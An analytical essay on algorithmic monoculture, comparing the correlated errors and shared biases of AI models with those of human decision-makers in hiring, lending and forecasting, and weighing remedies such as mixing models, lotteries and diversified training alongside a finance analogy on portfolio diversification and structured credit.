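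Independent judgement can become more valuable as the number of firms grows. Peng and Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), find that firms with separate evaluations can hire much better people than firms that share an algorithm, even if each separate evaluation is much less accurate. Hedden and Raghavan explain that a good candidate in Peng and Garg's model needs only one firm to recognise their merit, which is almost certain to happen when there are enough firms. Under the model's assumptions, only the best candidates then get jobs. Real evaluations are less independent than the model assumes. In the simulation with 20 language models, employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model and best with the newest model from each company. The newest models did better even though their errors were more similar than those of a random selection.

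In a more general version of the two-firm model, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each firm chooses the ranking that is best for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible combination of choices would achieve. This holds for any number of firms and rankings, as long as no candidate has a negative value and each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A shared model with a consistent bias can break the second condition, for example by usually ranking good applicants with unusual careers below weaker ones. The guarantee then becomes weaker, and if the bias is severe enough, there is no limit on the loss.

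## How human decision-makers compare

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the recruiters make independent errors. Premise 6 requires only that the people an AI model replaces share less of their error than the model's copies do. People in the same job often disagree a great deal, but they may still be biased in the same direction on average, and the usual test of disagreement cannot detect this.

### Noise audits

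That test is called a noise audit. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist explains that an organisation gives the same realistic case to employees who should be interchangeable and asks each for a precise figure. It then measures how much the figures vary, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

In 2015 Kahneman gave a series of cases to 48 underwriters, who set premiums at a large insurance company. Executives expected the premiums for the same case to differ by about 10 percent, but they typically differed by 55 percent. For example, one underwriter might set an annual premium of $9,500 and another $16,700 (*Our Big Problem Noise*, Insurance Thought Leadership). The company's claims adjusters differed by 43 percent (*How noisy is your company?*, strategy+business, 2021). At an investment firm, analysts who valued the same company from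 the same accounts differed by 44 percent on average (*Sounding the alarm on system noise*, McKinsey Quarterly).

One executive at the insurer put the annual cost of noise in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure adds the business lost through quotes that were too high to the losses on policies priced too low, so the two kinds of error do not offset each other. The effect on the net total depends on the kind of noise. According to strategy+business, level noise means some people give higher figures than others on everything, pattern noise means people react differently to particular cases, and occasion noise means one person varies from day to day. Marketplace's *When noise influences decision making* (2021), an excerpt from the book *Noise*, gives examples of level and occasion noise. Among US asylum judges who received their cases at random, one admitted 5 percent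 of applicants and another 88 percent, which is level noise. Software developers who estimated the same task on two different days gave figures that differed by 71 percent on average, which is occasion noise.

The audit's median difference of 55 percent could come from occasion noise or level noise, which would have very different effects on the company's total premium. If the underwriters' quotes roughly followed a normal distribution, that difference would mean a standard deviation of about 58 percent of the average quote. Suppose the 48 underwriters price a thousand policies each. If all their disagreement is occasion noise, the 48,000 errors are independent and typically shift the total premium by 58/√48,000, or about 0.3 percent. If it is all level noise, there are only 48 independent errors, and the typical shift is 58/√48, or about 8 percent.

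This kind of audit also misses any error that all the underwriters share. If each had quoted exactly twice as much, the percentage differences between their quotes would have been the same. Olivier Sibony, a co-author of *Noise*, uses a kitchen renovation as an example in McKinsey Quarterly. People's estimates of how long it will take differ, but nearly all are too short.

### Biases that people share

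Finding a shared bias requires a correct answer or an outcome to compare against. In the Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Noise*, discusses a comparison between an algorithm and judges who decide whether to release defendants on bail. The strictest judges could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2 percent as many people. Sunstein attributes this to the algorithm being less biased than the judges and having no noise. Judges in general, strict or lenient, did badly with the highest-risk defendants. Sunstein calls the cause Current Offense Bias, meaning that judges give too much weight to the present charge.

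Spreading cases over more judges would not remove a bias that all the judges share. The bias makes them too harsh on low-risk people facing serious charges and too lenient on high-risk people facing minor ones. These errors could leave the number of people in jail about right, even as needless detentions and avoidable crimes accumulated.

People who have never met can still err in the same direction. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Swiss geography and crime. On each question, most students guessed too low before seeing anyone else's answers, and the median guess was between 1 and 61 percent below the correct figure. The median guess for the number of rapes recorded in 2006 was 250, and the correct figure was 639. The average guess, and therefore the total, was too high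 on all six questions because a few students guessed enormous numbers.

A model that learns from people can acquire their biases, and the models that Spiro compared with Metaculus forecasters may have done so. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, warns that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if discrimination affected its inputs or the outcome it predicts. Replacing people with a model that has acquired their biases would leave the part of the net error due to those biases unchanged.

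### How closely people's errors move together

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares its correlation of 0.77 between models' errors with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, which Spiro attributes to a 2014 article by Mannes and colleagues. Two rough checks suggest that this range is too low for the comparison.

Spiro's own data provide one of them. If we ignore average bias, the error correlation is roughly a large crowd's mean squared error divided by a typical member's. The Metaculus community's mean squared error was 0.084, so a typical forecaster's would have been 0.084/0.3 = 0.28 with a correlation of 0.3, and 0.84 with a correlation of 0.1. Anyone who answers "50 percent" to every question gets 0.25. Unless typical Metaculus forecasters did worse than that, their errors had a correlation of about a third or more. This estimate is approximate, partly because the community forecast is a weighted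 median, not an average.

The other check uses an earlier manuscript, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), which compares the error of a panel's average with that of its average member. Averaging reduced the error by 37 percent in 40 sets of laboratory estimates from nearly 1,400 people, but by only 21 percent in about 28,000 forecasts of US economic indicators by professional economists. Averaging thirty independent, unbiased judges would reduce it by about 82 percent. By the formula for correlated judges, a large panel's typical error is √ρ times one member's, which gives a ρ of 0.63² ≈ 0.40 for the laboratory estimates and 0.79² ≈ 0.62 for the economists. This conversion is crude, because the formula uses squared errors and the manuscript uses absolute ones. It also counts any bias shared by the whole panel as correlation.

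Some of the economists' shared error must come from events that nobody could foresee six months ahead, and a model would make that error too. Still, the results fit recent analyses of professional forecasts, cited in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), which found that a crowd often has only a modest advantage over one forecaster picked at random. People probably share less of their error than models do, since ten people in Kohli's tests were equivalent to four to six independent votes and nine models to only about two. But the difference is likely much smaller than the gap between 0.77 and 0.1 to 0.3.

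### When people see one another's answers

The Zurich students worked in groups of twelve and estimated every quantity five times, with payment based only on accuracy. After each round, they saw the group's average on two questions, all twelve answers on two others, and neither on the remaining two. When they could see other people's answers, their estimates moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate.

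Lorenz and colleagues explain the result with an identity, in which all errors are squared:

error of the group's average = average error of its members − variance of their answers

Suppose the correct answer is 150 and two students guess 100 and 300. Their average, 200, has a squared error of 2,500. Their individual squared errors average 12,500, and the variance of their guesses is 10,000. After seeing each other's guesses, they change them to 180 and 220. Both students are now closer to the correct answer, so their average individual squared error falls to 2,900 and the variance to 400, but the squared error of their average is still 2,500. The correct answer also no longer lies between their guesses. Lorenz and colleagues likewise found that the truth moved towards the edge of the range of answers, which would mislead anyone who took the agreement as a sign of reliability.

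Contact of this kind makes people's errors more correlated without changing the net total, but in a company it can change the total as well. Sibony describes colleagues who would each have forecast a different inflation rate, but who move towards the boss's figure when the boss speaks first. The group's error then approaches the boss's error, much as if the company had copied one person.

### Employers that lean the same way

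Hiring is a good place to measure both the bias that employers share and how much they differ around it. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 very large firms. They sent four pairs of applications for each job, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. Overall, 24 percent of applications led to contact within 30 days, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average.

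The racial gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points between firms, and the fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, but the data were consistent with no firm favouring Black names. The average gender gap was close to zero, but its standard deviation between firms was 2.7 points, because some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

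If we treat the firms as 108 separate decision-makers of equal size, the differences between them typically shift the overall gap by only 1.9/√108, or about 0.2 points, for race and 0.3 points for gender. The firms' gender biases nearly cancel out, but almost all of the average racial gap remains. If every firm instead copied the hiring practice of one firm picked at random, the expected racial gap would still be 2.1 points, although the actual gap could be near zero or above 4. The gender gap would typically be 2.7 points in one direction or the other, instead of almost zero. Premise 6 therefore holds fairly well for these employers' gender bias and poorly for their racial bias.

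GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models Gao and colleagues tested, had almost the same racial gap as these firms, 2.12 points, though with different applications. Switching every firm to that model might have changed the total very little, but a later model with no detectable gap could have reduced it.

Employers can share a bias against a group without making the same mistakes about the same people. Bommasani and colleagues found that the number of applicants whom every firm rejected in this experiment was consistent with chance. Concentrating decisions does not always increase bias, either. Firms whose callbacks came from the same few phone numbers, a sign of centralised recruiting, had much smaller racial gaps, although these firms may also differ from others in other ways.

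### A less biased model against noisy officers

Suppose loan officers overcharge by $200 on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of $2,000, and a model overcharges every borrower by exactly $50. Across a million loans, the officers overcharge by a total of $200 million, give or take about $2 million, and the model by $50 million.

The copies' total error is a quarter of the officers', even though every copy makes the same error and the officers' effective number is a million. Individual borrowers also do better with the model, since an officer's typical error is about $2,000.

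If the officers also had personal biases, like the thousand officers considered earlier, their total would typically change by only about another $16 million. Over this many loans, the comparison depends mainly on the model's average bias and the mean of the officers' biases. The model has the smaller total unless the officers' mean is below about $50. A bank that has only run a noise audit does not know that mean.

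### When copying is still worse

The bank may also be wrong about the model's bias. Suppose it tested the model on 400 loans and found an average overcharge of $50, but the model's errors on individual loans have a standard deviation of $1,500. The standard error is $75, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −$100 to $200, so the model could be as biased as the officers.

Tests can also overstate a model's accuracy. Douven put 254 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market to 15 models without internet access. The large commercial models appeared to be 35.8 percent better than the small ones, but their advantage was only 8.9 percent on questions whose outcomes came after every model's training had ended. The earlier outcomes may have been in the training data. A bank that tests a model on old, well-documented cases could overestimate it for the same reason. People's past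 records can be similarly misleading. Mannes and colleagues note that Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of roughly 50 economists on a Wall Street Journal panel in the second half of 2005. In the next six months, he ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. Replacing every panelist's forecasts with his for those six months would have made the panel less accurate than its typical member on both measures.

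Uncertainty about the direction of a bias matters most when losses grow faster than errors. Suppose officers underprice loans by $50 on average, while a new model is equally likely to overprice or underprice them all by $100. Over a million loans, the officers cost the bank $50 million, and the model's expected loss is zero. But if the bank cannot survive a loss of more than $60 million, the officers have almost no chance of bankrupting it, while the model has a 50 percent chance, and an equal chance of gaining $100 million does not make up for that risk.

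Copies also do worse than people when everyone judges the same case. Suppose the model has a bias of $50 and case errors of $1,500, and the officers have a bias of $200, shared case errors of $300 and private errors of $2,000. Over a million separate loans, the model's net error is still far smaller, because the case errors largely cancel. But if a thousand lenders value the same building, the average of a thousand officers' valuations is typically wrong by about $370, and the average of a thousand copies' valuations by about $1,500. The average of even two officers would be slightly more accurate than the average of any number of copies.

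### Audits and corrections

One argument for using a single model is that it is easier to audit and correct than a thousand people. An auditor can submit the same application twice, changing only the name, and a fresh copy of the model will not remember the first version. Kline and colleagues needed more than 83,000 applications to identify 23 firms that discriminated against Black applicants, while keeping the expected share of false accusations to 5 percent. By the same standard, they identified only one firm that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women, although the variation between firms implies that more discriminated by gender. An audit of one model covers every employer that uses it in the same way.

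People can also resist correction. After a 1984 US law introduced binding sentencing guidelines, differences between judges fell considerably. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and according to strategy+business the disparity in sentences doubled. Kahneman told Nesterak that the judges were happier without the constraint. A bank that finds a $50 overcharge in its model, by contrast, can subtract $50 from every offer the same day. Sibony argues similarly in McKinsey Quarterly that the answer to biased algorithms is to make sure they are not biased rather than reject them all.

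But a mistaken correction also reaches every copy. OpenAI intended its sycophantic update as an improvement. Even a careful bank can increase a model's bias by correcting it on too little evidence. If errors on individual loans have a standard deviation of $1,500, an estimate of the bias from m loans has a standard error of $1,500/√m, and any error in the estimate becomes the model's new bias. With 900 loans, the standard error is $50, as large as the bias the bank set out to remove. A correction based on 100 loans would typically leave a bias of $150 in either direction, or $150 million over a million loans.

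A wrong instruction to a thousand officers would spread the same way, but some would misread or ignore it, and some might notice that the new prices looked odd. The bank can get part of that protection for its model by first applying the correction to a small share of new loans and checking enough of them against correct prices to reveal a mistake.

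## What added randomness and more models can change

A bank that cannot measure its model's bias well enough to correct it might instead try to make the copies less alike. It could raise the temperature, give each copy a different character or different instructions, or buy a second company's model. All of these can lower the error correlation ρ, but a lower correlation does not imply a smaller bias.

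### Less alike but just as wrong

For copies that judge the same case, ρ is the shared part of the variance divided by the total. It falls when the shared part shrinks, but also when the private part grows. Suppose a thousand copies value the same building with an average bias of $50 and a shared case error that is typically $1,500. The bank then adds randomness, which raises the standard deviation of the private errors from $500 to $2,000.

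| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation ρ | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Effective number of the thousand copies | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Typical error of one copy | $1,582 | $2,500 |
| Typical error of the average | $1,501 | $1,502 |

The effective number measures the average against a single copy. It more than doubles because the single copy has become worse, while the average has not improved.

Turning shared error into private error improves the average. Suppose the $1,500 shared error comes from two unrelated sources, $1,200 from the weights and $900 from the wording of the instructions (1,200² + 900² = 1,500²). If each copy's instructions are written independently, the wording errors differ from copy to copy and average out. With the original private errors of $500, ρ falls from 0.90 to 0.58, the typical error of the average falls to about $1,200, and no single copy gets worse. Added noise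 also lowers the correlation, so a lower correlation alone does not show which change occurred.

### Higher temperature

When a model chooses between two tokens, the software raises the ratio of their probabilities to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. Suppose the model that picks the first of two equally good essays 55 percent of the time does so at a temperature of 1. It would pick the first essay 60 percent of the time at 0.5, always at zero, and about 52.5 percent of the time at 2. A higher temperature can therefore shrink a bias in choices, though it never reverses one. It also weakens the model's preference for the better essay when the essays differ in quality. When the model gives a price instead, random variation that is as often upward as downward does not change the mean.

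Adding randomness by raising a model's temperature has had little benefit in experiments. *FAIRGAMER* (2025) tested the decisions of video game characters and found that raising DeepSeek-V3.2's temperature from 0 to 1 improved a fairness score by about 5 percent at most. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) found that GPT-4o agents preferred opinions from agents of their own group at all five temperatures tested, with no clear trend.

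More randomness can also increase bias. In *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns Nepali society, average agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as the temperature went up. Randomness pulls yes-or-no answers towards an even split, which would explain a rise if the right rate of agreement is near zero.

Changing a model's sampling settings hardly affects some of its preferences. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), a Qwen3 model asked to pick random numbers from 1 to 100 produced only 42, and neither other sampling settings nor step-by-step reasoning made models pick reliably at random. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that wrong answers also cluster. On many questions, a model gave the same wrong answer every time it was wrong, and this clustering was stronger in models built for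 reasoning.

### Personas and varied prompts

In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) had copies of one model act as a panel of five medical specialists who proposed, debated and ranked diagnoses. With Qwen-2.5-32B, two copies with the same temperature and persona (the character or role assigned in the instructions) had an error correlation of 0.690. The correlation was 0.677 with different temperatures and 0.648 with different personas. These figures come from few pairs of copies, so the differences may be due to chance.

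The panel still raised the share of correct diagnoses that reached the final list by 4 to 12 percentage points for every model except the smallest, and 35 separate answers from one Qwen model did not match the panel. A list of possible diagnoses improves when a single specialist thinks of a disease that the others missed, whereas an average price becomes more accurate only if errors offset each other. On the easiest quarter of cases, however, a smaller proportion of the diagnoses the panel listed were correct.

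Personas have helped less where copies have to agree on one answer. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025) had six small models classify passages from mathematics tutoring sessions, for a total of more than 77,000 decisions. Groups with mixed personas took longer to agree in four of the six models. Neither personas nor temperature reliably improved accuracy, and a single copy did at least as well as the group in most conditions.

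The choice of persona affects how correlated the errors are. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), an advocate and a domain expert played by the same model had an error correlation of 0.86, while the correlation between the advocate and a sceptic was 0.52 overall and 0.29 on one set of questions. But the system took a majority vote before the sceptic could use its veto, so the advocate and the expert could settle the answer without it. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that personas widened the range of opinions in all seven models tested, but that adding about 60 words of demographic detail had almost no further effect.

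Rewording the question is more promising, because it can turn an error that every copy shares into errors that differ between copies. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) put opinion questions to four models 30 times directly and 30 times inside different scenarios. Depending on the model, between 36 and 78 percent of 4,442 groups of questions produced a strong preference for one answer when asked directly. About a quarter of these preferences persisted across the scenarios. Further training reduced these deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and the shallow ones, which had not persisted, by 10.3. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so these preferences are not all errors, but a bank could run the same test on prices. Any overcharge that persisted across 30 differently worded sets of instructions would add up across deployments.

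### When another model helps

Suppose the bank sends half its loans to a second company's model. The first model overcharges by $50 on average. If the second overcharges by $10 on average, the net bias falls to $30, and if it undercharges by $50, the net bias is zero. But if it overcharges by $150, the net bias doubles to $100.

Models with unequal biases can still offset each other if they handle unequal shares of the loans. A model that undercharges by $200 would exactly balance the first model if it handled a fifth of the loans. The bank's income would be right, but four fifths of borrowers would pay $50 too much and the rest $200 too little. A bank that knew both biases would do better to correct each model directly. Mixing models is therefore mainly useful when nobody knows the biases. Its value then depends on how the available models' biases are spread around zero and how many customers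 each model serves.

### Unequal shares

Let model i have the share wᵢ of all use, with the shares adding up to 1. Suppose each model's error on a question has variance σ² and the correlation between any two models is ρ. The population's average error is the sum of the terms wᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ is the error of model i. Its variance has one term for each model and one for each ordered pair of different models:

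σ² × Σwᵢ² + ρσ² × Σwᵢwⱼ

The first sum is the concentration index H. Because the shares add up to 1, the second sum is 1 − H. The variance is therefore

σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)H]

and the effective number is 1/[ρ + (1−ρ)H]. With n equal shares, H is 1/n, which gives the earlier formula for correlated judges. With one model, H is 1 and so is the effective number. The formula leaves out the private errors of individual copies, which average out over millions of users.

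If the models' errors are unrelated, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²H. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Xavier Gabaix, 2011) uses this relationship to explain why independent shocks to firms can move a whole economy. If a million firms of equal size each have sales that vary by 10 percent a year for unrelated reasons, their total sales vary by only 0.01 percent. But if one firm accounts for a fifth of sales, its variation alone moves the total by 2 percent, however many small firms share the rest. Similarly, when one model has most of the users, the presence of dozens of small rivals does little to dilute its errors.

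The same reasoning applies to average biases. Suppose companies' models have biases that vary independently around a mean of m, with a standard deviation of τ. The expected square of the population's net bias is then m² + τ²H. If m is zero and τ is $30, the net bias is typically $24 when H is 0.66 and $16 when H is 0.28. If m is $40, the same change in H lowers it only from $47 to $43, and adding more companies would never bring it below $40.

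### What the usage figures measure

Those two values of H come from *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a study of AI financial advisers. The higher value describes consumer chatbots and the lower one business use. With ρ = 0.39, the average correlation in the panel of nine models, the effective number is about 1.3 for consumer chatbots and 1.8 for business use, compared with a limit of 2.6 for any number of models. Kohli's figures are higher, at 2.0 and 2.7, mainly because Kohli treats 40 percent of the variation in advisers' views as specific to each client.

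The consumer figure is based on ChatGPT's 80.5 percent share in September 2026, as measured by the web analytics company Statcounter. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) explains that the company counts referrals, which are visits to other websites through a link in a chatbot. Someone who asks for help with a letter and clicks on nothing is not counted. Grok is also missing because it does not identify itself when it sends people to a site.

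Other measures show much less concentration. In estimates from the analytics company Similarweb, cited in Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), ChatGPT received 56.6 percent of visits to chatbots' own websites in October. These estimates exclude phone apps and assistants built into other products. In app data from the firm Apptopia, reported by Fortune (2026), ChatGPT's share had fallen to 45.3 percent. The shares also change quickly. In Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from about 76 to 53 percent in the year to May 2026.

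The business figure comes from *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which is an investor in Anthropic. Based on a survey of about 500 US decision-makers, it estimates that Anthropic had the largest share of 2025 spending on direct access to models, at 40 percent. A rival survey by a16z, of 100 executives at large companies, puts OpenAI's share of spending at about 56 percent. The Decoder points out that a16z is an investor in OpenAI. Measuring share by spending also gives an expensive model more weight than a cheap one that makes the same number of decisions.

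| What the shares measure | Largest shares | H | Effective number if ρ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals to websites, September 2026 | ChatGPT 80.5% | 0.66 | 1.3 |
| Referrals to websites, April 2026 | ChatGPT 76.9%, Gemini 9.0% | 0.61 | 1.3 |
| Visits to chatbot websites, October 2026 | ChatGPT 56.6%, Gemini 24.7%, Claude 11.7% | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| Chatbot apps, early 2026 | ChatGPT 45.3%, Gemini 25.2%, Grok 15.2% | about 0.3 | 1.7 |
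| Business spending, 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 0.28 | 1.8 |
| Business spending, executives' forecast for 2026 | OpenAI 53%, Anthropic 18%, Google 18% | about 0.35 | 1.7 |

Changing the measure can more than halve H, but it raises the effective number only from 1.3 to 1.8, because most of the remaining variance comes from the correlation between models. None of the measures exactly fits a particular decision. Several products can run on the same underlying model, which makes the true H higher, while one company may offer several models. For borrowers in one country, the relevant shares are those of the models that its lenders use. The effective numbers apply only to users who ask about the same thing.

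### Choosing among equally accurate models

The remaining proposals apply to the decision rather than the model's answers. One uses the fact that many models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four accounts of a murder conflict.

A lender can search this set for the model with the smallest gap between groups, and US anti-discrimination law may require a reasonable search. Choosing that model reduces bias if the smaller gap also holds for new applicants. Creel and Hellman proposed in 2022 that decision-makers choose a model from the set at random. If ten employers do so independently, an applicant whom one model underrates has a better chance elsewhere. But the expected bias of a randomly chosen model is the mean over the whole set, so if every accurate model underestimates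 musicians' incomes, the chosen one will too.

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, doubt that the set of equally accurate models offers enough variety. There are over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 qualified applicants, all equally good if only qualification matters. In a case study of healthcare places, equally accurate models produced selections that did not represent the full range of equally good choices. Many of the less discriminatory selections never appeared, and the same people kept missing out. Jain and colleagues give three reasons: researchers can find only some of the models, decision-makers always take the people with the best scores, and the data can lead every good model to give certain qualified people high risk scores.

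By definition, choosing within the set reduces accuracy on the test data only slightly, though models that tie on a test may perform differently in use. It reduces consistency more. Two branches of a bank with different models could give the same applicant different answers, and neither could justify its answer by saying that its model was more accurate.

### Drawing lots

A lottery among qualified candidates has a larger effect. Suppose five funds each award ten grants, the same 25 qualified students apply to all five, and a student may hold several grants. If the funds share a model and take its top ten, ten students get five grants each and fifteen get none. If each fund instead draws ten names at random, each student has a 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, chance of getting no grant, so on average about two students get none.

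Unlike noise added to a loan price, this lottery can reduce the average bias. Once a student is in the draw, the model's score no longer affects their chances, so errors in the ranking have no effect. Errors about who qualifies still have their full effect. A student whom the shared model wrongly classifies as unqualified enters none of the five draws.

How much accuracy a lottery loses depends on how well the model's scores predict which qualified students would benefit most. Suppose the benefit of a grant has a standard deviation of $5,000 among qualified students and a correlation of 0.3 with the scores. The top ten by score would then gain about $1,400 more each, on average, than ten students drawn at random. If the scores did not predict benefit within the qualified group, the lottery would lose no accuracy. It would still be inconsistent, since two students with identical records could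 get different results.

In 2024, Jain and co-authors suggested a more limited form of randomization, in which decision-makers draw lots only for people about whom equally good models give different results. This keeps decisions consistent in clear cases. But if all the models make the same mistake about someone, that person is left out of the lottery because the results match.

### Training models to fail on different people

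Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer can use one dataset to train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. The simplest method is to split the data and train each model on its own part. Suppose each training run has a 10 percent chance of producing a model that misjudges a certain applicant. Three models trained on separate parts then have a 0.1 percent chance of all misjudging that applicant, compared with 10 percent for three copies of one model.

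To keep each of the three models as accurate as before, the developer needs three times as much data. If the amount of data is fixed, each model learns from less of it and may make more mistakes. Suppose one model trained on all the data wrongly rejects 5 percent of good applicants, while two models trained on separate halves each wrongly reject 8 percent, independently of each other. For every 100 good applicants who apply to two lenders, the lenders make 10 wrong rejections in total if they share one model and 16 if they use separate models. But with separate models, the share of good applicants rejected by both lenders falls from 5 percent to 0.64 percent.

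Making some shared failures less likely requires more data, whatever the method. If one qualified applicant in a thousand belongs to a rare group, a random sample of 1,000 qualified applicants has a 37 percent chance of containing nobody from that group, and every model trained on the sample may reject the whole group. Reducing that chance to 1 percent takes about 4,600 applicants, and reducing it to 0.1 percent takes about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the data required must grow with the logarithm of the desired reduction.

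They also analyse models trained on the same data with different random starting points. The chance that all the models misjudge a person can shrink exponentially as their number grows if two conditions hold. First, a given starting point must nearly always lead to the same prediction for that person, whichever sample the developer collected. Second, a training run must be more likely to judge the person correctly than incorrectly. Training methods that meet the first condition need so much data that splitting the sample usually requires less. The second condition fails for people the method is consistently biased against, because most starting points lead to the same wrong answer for them.

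These results are theorems about yes-or-no predictions and do not include experiments on language models. Cohen and colleagues leave to future work both a training objective that directly penalises joint errors and the case of companies that adapt the same pretrained model.

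## How diversification works and fails in finance

A bank that spreads its loan decisions across several companies' models diversifies as an investor does by buying several shares. The benefit depends on how closely the models' errors, or the shares' returns, move together. Economists have studied this in finance since the 1950s, and investors have lost a lot of money by misjudging it.

### What more holdings can remove

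Suppose a share's annual return has a standard deviation, or volatility, of 40 percent. An investor who puts all their money into that share could lose much of it in one bad year. Suppose they instead divide the money equally among many such shares, and the returns of each pair have a correlation of 0.25. The formula for correlated judges then gives the portfolio's volatility.

| Number of shares | Volatility if the correlation is 0.25 | Volatility if the shares are independent |
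|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 22.8% | 12.6% |
| 100 | 20.3% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 1.3% |

When the correlation between shares is 0.25, the first ten shares in a portfolio bring most of the reduction in volatility. However many more are added, the portfolio's volatility never falls below 20 percent, which is a single share's volatility of 40 percent multiplied by √0.25.

An older rule told investors to spread their money over all the securities with the highest expected return and rely on the law of large numbers to remove the risk. The economist Harry Markowitz rejected this rule in *Portfolio Selection* (1952), arguing that returns are "too intercorrelated" for the law to apply, so diversification cannot remove all the variance. In *Markowitz Revisited* (1976), he called this limit the "law of the average covariance". In the example, the average covariance between two shares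 is 0.25 × 40² = 400, and its square root is the 20 percent floor.

The number of holdings is therefore a poor guide to safety. In Markowitz's example, a portfolio of sixty railway securities is less diversified than one of the same size that also includes utilities, mines and manufacturers, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. If railway shares had a correlation of 0.6, sixty of them would have a volatility of about 31 percent, well above the 22.8 percent for ten shares with a correlation of 0.25.

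Sharpe (1964), in *Capital Asset Prices*, divided a share's risk into two parts. In the simplest version, the return on a share is

return = constant + β × market return + the share's own part

The number β (beta) measures how strongly the share responds to the market as a whole. Suppose β is 1 and the market's volatility is 20 percent. The market then accounts for 400 (20 squared) of the share's variance of 1,600. The other 1,200 comes from events specific to the company, such as a factory fire or a successful product. If these events are unrelated across companies, their effects cancel out in a large portfolio, and the 400 from the market remains. Sharpe called this remaining part systematic risk and attributed it to swings in the economy.

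Sharpe's theory also says which risks earn a reward. Investors can remove a share's own risk at no cost by holding other shares, so they do not need to be paid for it. They cannot remove systematic risk this way, so they will hold shares with a high β only if those shares promise a higher return. If a riskless asset pays 3 percent and the market is expected to return 8 percent, the theory gives

expected return = 3% + β × (8% − 3%)

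A drug company that depends on one clinical trial might have a volatility of 60 percent and a β of 0.5, and a builder a volatility of 40 percent and a β of 1.5. The drug company's shares are more volatile, but their expected return is 5.5 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the builder's. Sharpe's Nobel lecture, *Capital Asset Prices with and without Negative Holdings* (1990), stressed that expected return depends on market risk, not on total risk as people often believe. The theory assumes that all investors agree about the prospects of every asset and can borrow and lend at the same rate, which the 1964 paper called "undoubtedly unrealistic".

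### Safe claims from risky loans

In the years before 2008, banks used diversification to turn risky mortgages into securities that most investors considered nearly risk-free. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the method with two bonds. Each has a 10 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank puts both into a pool and sells two claims on it, called tranches. The junior claim takes the first dollar of losses, so it pays only if neither bond defaults. The senior claim loses only if both default.

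If p is each bond's chance of default and ρ is the correlation between defaults, the chance that both default is p² + ρp(1−p).

| Default correlation | Senior claim fails | Junior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 13.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two chances add up to 20 percent whatever the correlation, so the expected loss on the whole pool stays at 20 cents. A higher correlation only moves expected loss from the junior claim to the senior one, whose buyers thought they were safe.

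Larger pools seem to produce even safer claims. With three independent bonds, the most senior of three claims fails only 0.1 percent of the time. Banks could also pool the risky claims again. A junior claim on two independent bonds fails 19 percent of the time, but a new senior claim on two such junior claims from separate pools fails only 3.6 percent of the time.

All this depends on the correlation between defaults, which is hard to estimate if whatever causes it hasn't happened for years. Suppose house prices fall in one year out of ten. Mortgages default 5 percent of the time when prices rise and 55 percent of the time when they fall, and are otherwise independent. The average default rate is 10 percent, and two mortgages both default 3.25 percent of the time. But an analyst with data only from years of rising prices would estimate a default rate of 5 percent and a joint rate of 0.25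 percent. The true risk of the senior claim is 13 times the estimated joint rate, and when prices do fall, the claim fails about 30 percent of the time.

### Small errors in the inputs

Coval and colleagues simulated how sensitive such securities were to errors of this kind, using 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years and would repay half its value if it did. The default correlation was 0.20 within a pool and zero between pools. Each pool had a junior claim that absorbed losses up to 6 percent of the pool, a middle claim that absorbed losses from 6 to 12 percent, and a senior claim that absorbed the rest. They then combined the 40 middle claims into a second pool with the same three layers. The simulated default rates determined the ratings, which from highest to lowest are AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C.

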